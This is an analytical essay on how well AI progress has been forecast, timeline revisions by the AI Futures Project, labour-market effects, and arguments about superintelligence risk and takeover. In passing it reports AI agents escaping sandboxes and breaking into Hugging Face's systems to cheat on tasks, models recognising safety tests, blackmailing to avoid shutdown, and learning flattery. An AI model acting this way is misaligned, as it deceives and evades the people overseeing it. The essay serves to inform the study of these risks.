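The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so on that question the scores are:

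- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both groups would have scored far better with a forecast of 50 percent. If no AI had reached the standard, however, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect. An event with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 cases, so one result isn't enough to show that the superforecasters' estimate was unreasonable.

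The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. A general lack of imagination would not explain why forecasts in the same tournament were too cautious about AI and too hopeful about hydrogen.

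Forecasts of AI have also become more accurate since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results with forecasts from a survey whose questions were fixed in advance. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40 percent by the end of the year, and the best model scored 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62 percent and AI scored 82. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. They expected 88 percent, and the best model reached 81.

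Underestimates have continued in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this was wrong too, though the case was less clear on a closer look.

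### Forecasts that were too high

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, almost thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could not clean a hotel room or understand a child's story. Many tasks that people find easy, such as recognizing a face, turned out to be much harder to program than logic. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, so it was natural to expect that machines would soon manage easier things.

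Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

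His remark predicted both what AI could do and what would happen to radiologists. Programs did become very good at finding certain abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. And if software makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that the best score on the SWE-bench Verified test would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of that year. The best score reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Slow institutions can't explain the miss, because the forecast was about a test score, so forecasts of AI capabilities can also be too high.

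### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* describes how AI might automate AI research in 2027 and then far surpass human ability. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says a reader who missed the date might take the earlier scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*.

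The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given for AGI, by which each thought it had an even chance of arriving. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a more demanding standard than human-level AI. The 2018 figure is a reconstruction, and the April 2026 figures come from subtracting the year and a half by which the project said its medians had moved.

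| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo and July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported in January that the project had postponed its doomsday from 2027 into the 2030s, but they had compared the most likely single year in the earlier forecast with the median in the later one. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and the remaining 45 percent to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 percent. The title *AI 2027* made the two easy to confuse, and in November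 2025 the project added a note to the scenario to explain the difference.

The dates had still moved later by two to four years. Lifland moved his partly because he had found errors in the project's model and partly because he had lowered his estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. They averaged over categories of predictions to get this figure, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent.

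The dates moved earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Going from tasks that take a person five hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires between eight and nine doublings, which take almost four years at 5.5 months each and less than three at 4 months each.

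In August the project made only slight changes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They also said their future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the resulting delay will not count against those forecasts.

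The largest recent change in forecasts came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The group put the chance of AGI, in the demanding sense, before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

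The main reason for the new forecast was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders cannot fully examine. The evaluators write that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

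Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but soon had doubts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research at one company is evidence about the automation of AI research, but little evidence about whether the resulting AI would surpass experts in everything else. He also thinks Anthropic's researchers probably had more computing power for experiments than the usual trend suggests. In one model he cites, having twice the usual amount would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

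He also doubts Anthropic's staff polls, in which the reported speedup reached twelvefold by October. Even a sevenfold speedup, he calculates, would mean that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the newest models, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3-fold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI's staff could have fallen back on GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's staff were estimating how much AI helped them. But it suggests that people overestimate their own speed.

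Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they can foresee should already be in the forecast. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, which suggests that he had been underestimating AI and was correcting too slowly. The later revisions, which went in both directions, look healthier. A skeptic might point out that Kokotajlo's forecast put AGI four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026. The November forecast is easier to test than most, because 2027 begins in less than a month.

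### Effects on work and the economy

The AI Futures Project's biggest error so far was expecting AI to become much more important to the public by mid-2026. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether the survey was a bad measure, since AI seems to them a much more prominent subject than it was a year ago.

Revenue forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. Participants in the survey for 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks dated claims about AI, cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its own earlier projections.

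The broader economic figures for 2026 are less dramatic. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of the range of growth rates over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in that quarter, partly because of investment in AI. But building a data center adds to national output even if no one later uses it to work more productively.

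AI may already be affecting young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October, in *Generative AI* (2026), that French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, a decline that must have another cause. These studies suggest that AI is making it harder for some people to start a career, but they do not yet show how much of the gap it causes.

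The clearest evidence comes from programming, where AI is strongest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not increase. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

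Amdahl's law is one way to interpret these numbers. If coding made up about 36 percent of the work on a project, AI that made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else would raise releases by 30 percent. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. AI Forecast Ledger quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica on a study in which this kind of human review offset the gains.

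The present figures are consistent with both slow diffusion and rapid change. People who expect slow diffusion will see the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Those who expect rapid change will answer that the 36 percent is not fixed, since AI can learn to review and test code too, and that studies published in 2026 mostly describe people using older and weaker models. The evidence would start to favor one account if AI took over much of the reviewing. If releases then caught up with code, the bottleneck would have been temporary. If another obstacle took its place, such as a shortage of customers who want more software, slow diffusion would look like the better explanation.

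The figures so far are evidence against forecasts that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026. It is reasonable to reply that it's still early only if one is willing to give a date by which the forecast should have come true. Without a date, Simon's followers could have defended his forecast the same way in 1985.

### Choosing questions in hindsight

Simon and Hinton often appear on lists of bad predictions because they were famous and wrong. The MATH benchmark appears on lists of underestimates for a similar reason, but few people mention that Steinhardt's forecasting contest also included an image benchmark on which AI progressed more slowly than expected. Like Clarke's list, these lists are not a fair sample of past forecasts.

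Ball writes that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, but he gives no count. One of his examples is a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball may well be right to find this absurd, but the decade isn't over, so the forecast can't be counted as wrong yet.

Even carefully scored forecasts can be misread. When critics claimed that forecasts about AI on its platform were barely better than chance, Metaculus replied that they had either picked a small subset of the questions or treated a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin toss. Lower Brier scores are better, and a coin toss scores 0.25. A forecaster who was 71 percent confident every time and right 71 percent of the time would score about 0.207, which is useful but far from perfect. Comparing two people's scores is also misleading if one of them answered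 easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction that reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones.

Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute fixed their questions in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. But the choice of questions could still skew the comparison, because it is much easier to write a question about a test score than about whether AI has made a government less competent. AI also tends to improve fastest where a clear test exists, so the scored forecasts may exaggerate how much people underestimate AI progress in general.

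### From benchmarks to superintelligence

The 2022 tournament also asked about human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause it at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1 percent and the experts' was 6 percent. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for persuasion, but their estimates moved only slightly closer.

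The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that now have answers and their worry about the distant future. Accuracy on those questions is therefore not a good reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction over the other's. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, but someone can expect it soon and still think that people will control it.

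Waiting until 2100 will not settle the matter either, because nobody could compare the forecasts if humanity were destroyed, and its survival would barely favor one over the other. If humanity reaches 2100 without AI destroying it, the superforecasters will score 0.00001 and the experts 0.0009, both nearly perfect. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible should then give the superforecasters' estimate a 50.7 percent probability of being the correct one.

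Forecasters can also get good Brier scores by betting against upheaval. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 possible disasters a 2 percent chance, and one of them happens. The forecaster's average score is 0.0196, where lower is better. Someone who called all 50 impossible would score 0.0200, almost as good, despite having been certain that the one real disaster could not happen. In the tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Such a rule is usually right, but it would fail to predict the arrival of superintelligence.

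Past forecasts are more useful for the period before superintelligence. The errors on MATH and the olympiad show that a low probability from a respected group is weak grounds for ruling out a leap in capability, while Simon's and Hinton's errors show that a leap need not transform society when predicted. The tournament's next large batch of questions is due in 2030 and includes some on social effects, such as the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Another is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

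## Optimistic and pessimistic accounts of the long run

People who write about superintelligence can change their outlook quickly, although journalists often sort them into optimists and pessimists. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. He gave a warning in September, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said he was confident that people could create AI that stays under their control. He warned of danger again in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

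Bengio has not necessarily contradicted himself. He thinks that companies are building AI in a dangerous way and that a safer way exists, so he can sound cheerful or grim depending on which of the two he is discussing. It is more useful to ask which propositions a person accepts. People who are hopeful about the long run usually rely on one of these:

- Superintelligence is far away, or the idea is confused.
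- Superintelligence is coming, and people can keep it safe.
- Superintelligence is coming, and delay is more dangerous than haste.

People who are fearful usually rely on one of these:

- AI systems will seize power.
- People will lose influence by degrees, even if no system seizes power.
- People will use AI to commit mass murder or to rule everyone else.

Nothing prevents a person from accepting propositions on both lists, and several of the best-known writers do.

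### Superintelligence is far away or a confused idea

Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to develop "world models" for robots and industry. Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, report that the company raised 890 million euros in its first round. LeCun's argument, as he has put it in interviews this year, has four steps:

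1. Language models depend on recorded information and do not understand the physical world well.
2. Making them bigger will therefore not produce human-level AI, which needs a new kind of system that can predict what will happen around it.
3. AI will improve gradually, in one field after another, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.
4. With proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

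He said at the VivaTech fair in Paris that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on October 12, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He added that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

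That exception is large because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software. AI could speed up this research, and perhaps help to find the new kind of system LeCun wants, without understanding everyday physics. LeCun also does not claim that human-level AI is impossible, and he is working on what he thinks it requires. If AMI Labs succeeds, he will have to rely on gradual progress and safety standards alone.

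The comparison with jets supports his view if early AI accidents are small. Investigators studied crashes, engineers corrected the designs, and flying became very safe. Gradual progress in AI would allow more of this kind of learning, but it would not protect people from slowly losing influence.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and called such incidents "totally preventable". Better sandboxes might well have prevented this one. But the agents were doing exactly what they were asked only if their instructions were to get a good result by any means, which is the kind of misunderstanding Wiener feared. Better sandboxes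 also work only while engineers are better at building them than agents are at escaping.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the newspaper *Libération*, he said superintelligence was "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term", and very harmful once it dominates public debate. This is milder than Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Jordan mostly objects to the effect of such talk on young people and technology, and someone could agree with him and still expect superintelligence.

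### Superintelligence is coming, and people can keep it safe

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described what he calls powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which falls somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence.

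Amodei expects such a country to change the world quickly but not overnight, because he sees five limits on what intelligence can do:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells grow no faster for a genius. |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, far ahead. |
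| Human rules and habits | A new drug has to go through clinical trials. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light. |

He thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits in time. In biology, he estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people make many of them, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes in other organisms.

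The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and nobody knows how many of them a country of geniuses would have tried and failed to turn into tools. But a tenfold speedup does not seem absurd if each genius can design experiments and direct the people and robots who carry them out.

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to the dangers. His case that people can overcome the danger from AI's own behavior runs roughly as follows:

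1. Developers can train AI to have a good and stable character. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document of principles that it calls a constitution.
2. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of deception that do not show in its behavior.
3. Companies can monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find.
4. Laws can make careless companies do the same.
5. If one of these defenses fails, another may still work.

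He concludes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

The same essay provides some of the best evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's inner workings so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. A good test result may therefore show only that a model behaves well in tests, which would mean relying more on the other defenses.

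Amodei also thought it feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution. How reassuring this would be depends on the violation rate and the number of decisions Claude makes. If a million copies each made a thousand decisions a day and one decision in ten million was a violation, there would be a hundred violations a day. Most would presumably be trivial, and one misbehaving copy is easier to stop than a million misbehaving together.

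Amodei is one of the optimists, but he wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both "how radical the upside of AI could be" and how bad its risks could be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he still thinks governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. The two claims are consistent, because anyone who expects AI to remain weak will expect little good or harm from it. Both depend on his forecast of how capable AI will become. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January he still thought it might be only a year or two away. AI has since met one of his criteria by proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, but no public model fits his whole description.

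### Delay is more dangerous than haste

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Shin (2023) describes it as a manifesto for a utopia of shared wealth and great productivity. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. The argument has these steps:

1. AI can improve nearly everything people care about, from the tutoring of children to medicine and climate change.
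2. AI is a machine that people own and control. It has no motives, so it will not decide to kill anyone.
3. Higher productivity creates jobs, so AI will not put people out of work.
4. Developing AI is therefore a moral obligation.

In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) say that the free market should decide AI's future. Andreessen wrote in a manifesto in October 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives".

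A calculation shows how much this depends on the second step. About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. It would still save more people than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

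This counts only people alive today. Andreessen's conclusion follows only if the danger is tiny or delay would barely reduce it. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, since companies could spend the extra year doing what they would have done anyway.

Andreessen thinks the danger is tiny because machines are not alive and want nothing. But a chess program also wants nothing, and it still acts to defeat its opponent. He conceded that AI would help bad people do bad things, but answered that existing laws already forbid most of those things. His firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a recording of the same conversation, in January 2026, so it evidently still stands by his argument.

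### AI systems will seize power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title leaves out a condition. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the same institute, expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. They also think that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

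1. A superintelligent system will pursue goals.
2. The goals will be the wrong ones.
3. The system will resist correction.
4. It will have enough power to win.

If all four are true, people lose control permanently. They would probably also die, because the system would use the land, energy and materials they need to live.

Words such as "pursue" are open to Andreessen's objection, but Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that they are shorthand. Training by trial and error produces a system that acts as if it wanted whatever earned it rewards, and the argument depends only on this behavior.

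Bengio also bases the first premise on how models are trained. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, much of it produced to achieve the writers' own goals. They then let the model attempt tasks and adjust it so that successful behavior becomes more likely. After training, the model keeps choosing actions that lead to success, even though it no longer receives rewards. Companies have good reason to want this, because customers will pay for an assistant that finishes a long job unsupervised.

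The second premise rests on how little control developers have over a model's goals. A modern model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and developers cannot write a goal into them directly. They reward behavior instead, and many goals could produce the same behavior during training. For example, developers wanted honest assistants but rewarded answers that people approved of, and the models learned to flatter. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values.

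The third premise is Russell's argument that a system cannot achieve its goal once someone has turned it off. Experiments offer some support. Amodei reports that when researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and that other companies' models often did the same. Critics call such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognize only afterwards. The experiments show that models can behave this way, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so in other settings.

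To support the fourth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone playing chess against the program Stockfish. The player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will lose the game. Amodei rejects their conclusion but agrees that a country of geniuses that chose to take over the world would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. The geniuses would have no bodies, but they could take over existing machines, and many people already work for someone they have never met. He also doubts that good AI systems would reliably restrain bad ones, because companies train them in similar ways, so they might all fail together.

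The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it began with only a king and a pawn. A superintelligent system would begin with whatever access people had given it, so the fourth premise depends partly on how much access that is.

### Grace's gaps in the takeover argument

Katja Grace, who led the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also compiled the best-known list of gaps in the takeover argument. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she says that some of the gaps may be fillable, though she does not know how to fill them.

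Grace first challenges the term "goal-directed". An ordinary thermostat is goal-directed in a weak sense. At the other extreme is a machine that would buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Only systems near that extreme have a reason to control everything. Grace calls such a machine a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. She doubts that customers would want one. Employers often prefer workers who follow rules to workers who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

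Defenders of the argument answer that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so will drift towards the dangerous extreme. Grace gives a counterexample in which a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The system notices the inconsistency involving oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

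She also described what the world might look like if this gap mattered, which makes her essay easier to test than most. Demand would be mainly for systems like GPT and DALL-E that turn an input into an output, and companies would easily avoid agents. That now looks wrong, since companies compete to sell agents. But Bengio describes the agents in this year's incidents as escaping in order to cheat on their assigned tasks, which is alarming but closer to the behavior of an unscrupulous employee than to that of a system amassing vast resources to pursue a simple goal.

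Grace's second group of objections concerns wrong goals. People disagree about values, so human values cover a range rather than a single point. The takeover argument requires a catastrophically large gap between the values a system learns and the values its trainers intended, so showing that some gap exists is not enough. More training data should narrow the gap. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, and that if boredom were left out, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose does not look human either, yet image generators hardly ever forget the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

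The obvious reply is that a system can know what people value without acting on it. Grace accepts that *d* could be almost anything if training can produce a system that pretends to share its trainers' goals until it is free to act on its own. Whether this gap can be filled therefore depends largely on whether such systems arise, which is harder to find out when models recognize that they are being tested.

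A third objection is that dangerous ambition requires distant goals. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for better chess lessons. Similarly, a system whose goals end with today's task would have little use for world domination. This is a good point about current assistants, but it will apply less as companies give agents longer assignments, such as managing a pension fund, that require goals in the distant future.

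Grace also questions the premise about power, arguing that humans came to dominate other animals largely by pooling knowledge rather than through individual intelligence. The argument also seems to imply that corporations, which already have abilities and goals that no individual has, should have destroyed humanity by now. The comparison with corporations fails in one important respect, because they consist of people, who need to eat and can refuse orders.

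This shows that the premises are matters of degree, and that Yudkowsky and Soares need nearly all of them to turn out badly for their conclusion to hold. It does not show that a takeover is unlikely, and a much weaker case would be enough to justify government precautions.

Amodei rejects the strong argument for a similar reason. He thinks it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. Based on Anthropic's research, he thinks models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training data rather than pursuing one narrow goal. But he finds a more moderate version plausible. Models already behave strangely for many reasons, and some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive. A model might conclude that it is playing a video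 game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or that humans deserve to die because they eat animals. This version is harder to refute because it does not need a theory of power-seeking, but its probability is also harder to estimate.

Much of the remaining dispute is over whether people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky holds that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they will not survive to correct a fatal mistake. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts this but argues that earlier failures can still teach something about how to succeed. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument compare AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However carefully its keepers study it while it is small, there will be a first day on which it could burn the city down, and what they have learned must still hold on that day. That day would come even if the dragon grew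 slowly, but its keepers would have longer to study it when it was nearly full-grown. If AI progressed slowly, developers could also use systems of about human ability to work on alignment. A very fast intelligence explosion would leave no time for either, so someone who expects one has much better grounds for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

### People will lose influence by degrees

The gradual scenario has nothing to do with dragons. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports it with an argument in six steps:

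1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and even deliberate acts lose their force. A strike by workers whom nobody needs is only an absence.
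4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will be better at delivering them.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second step is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived in an economy without human workers. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of national output, and according to the paper, labor's share of output has been about 60 percent for over a century. People earn money by working, and their spending determines much of what the economy produces. If labor's share fell towards zero, people would lose much of that influence unless someone gave them another income.

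Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people are comfortable and may even be richer than today, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous in the statistics. The paper counts even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential. Some people might accept that version, so whether it is a catastrophe depends partly on values.

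Oil states are a rough test of the claim about governments. Rulers who live on oil money need less from their citizens, and many such rulers are autocrats. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive at least some loss of citizens' leverage. Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and civil servants, however, so it is a much easier test than a state that didn't need them at all.

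*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that in these scenarios each loss of influence leads only to further losses, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In history, people have usually noticed what was happening to them and fought about it. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through.

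The original paper anticipates part of this objection by arguing that resistance in one area will meet pressure from the others. Its claim that competition puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage is plausible for two delivery firms, but less so for a country that can regulate both. This year has brought some opposition of the kind the critics expected. Bengio told the Security Council that leaders of many countries had called that week for control of the most advanced AI. But exercising control is much harder than calling for it, and governments were reacting to dramatic incidents, which a slow loss of influence might never produce.

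Opposition could also cause trouble. People act on what they expect. A false rumor of bankruptcy, for example, can bankrupt a bank by starting a run on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that begins because people expect superintelligence, whether or not it comes. On this account, the gradual scenario is less likely than it seems, but the alternative may be violent conflict.

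The scenario also depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will remain essential at many points, people will keep some of their bargaining power.

### People will misuse the power

Bengio named three global threats at the Security Council: catastrophic misuse, for instance by terrorists, the concentration of power, and loss of control. The first two would remain even if AI always did what its owner wanted. Amodei gives the most detailed argument about terrorism:

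1. Killing people on a vast scale takes both ability and motive.
2. The two rarely go together. Someone who can engineer a virus probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose.
3. AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive.
4. If enough people have both, sooner or later one of them will act.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the third step matters so much. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would kill millions if they could, and one person in 100,000 has the ability. If ability and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI gave the ability to one person in ten, the expected number would be 80.

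Making a weapon takes more than instructions, however. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members and made sarin, a nerve gas, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than a contagious disease could. Amodei observes that even groups like this one could not make or obtain a contagious agent. Step-by-step guidance from an AI might change that, but it could not provide manual skill or a laboratory.

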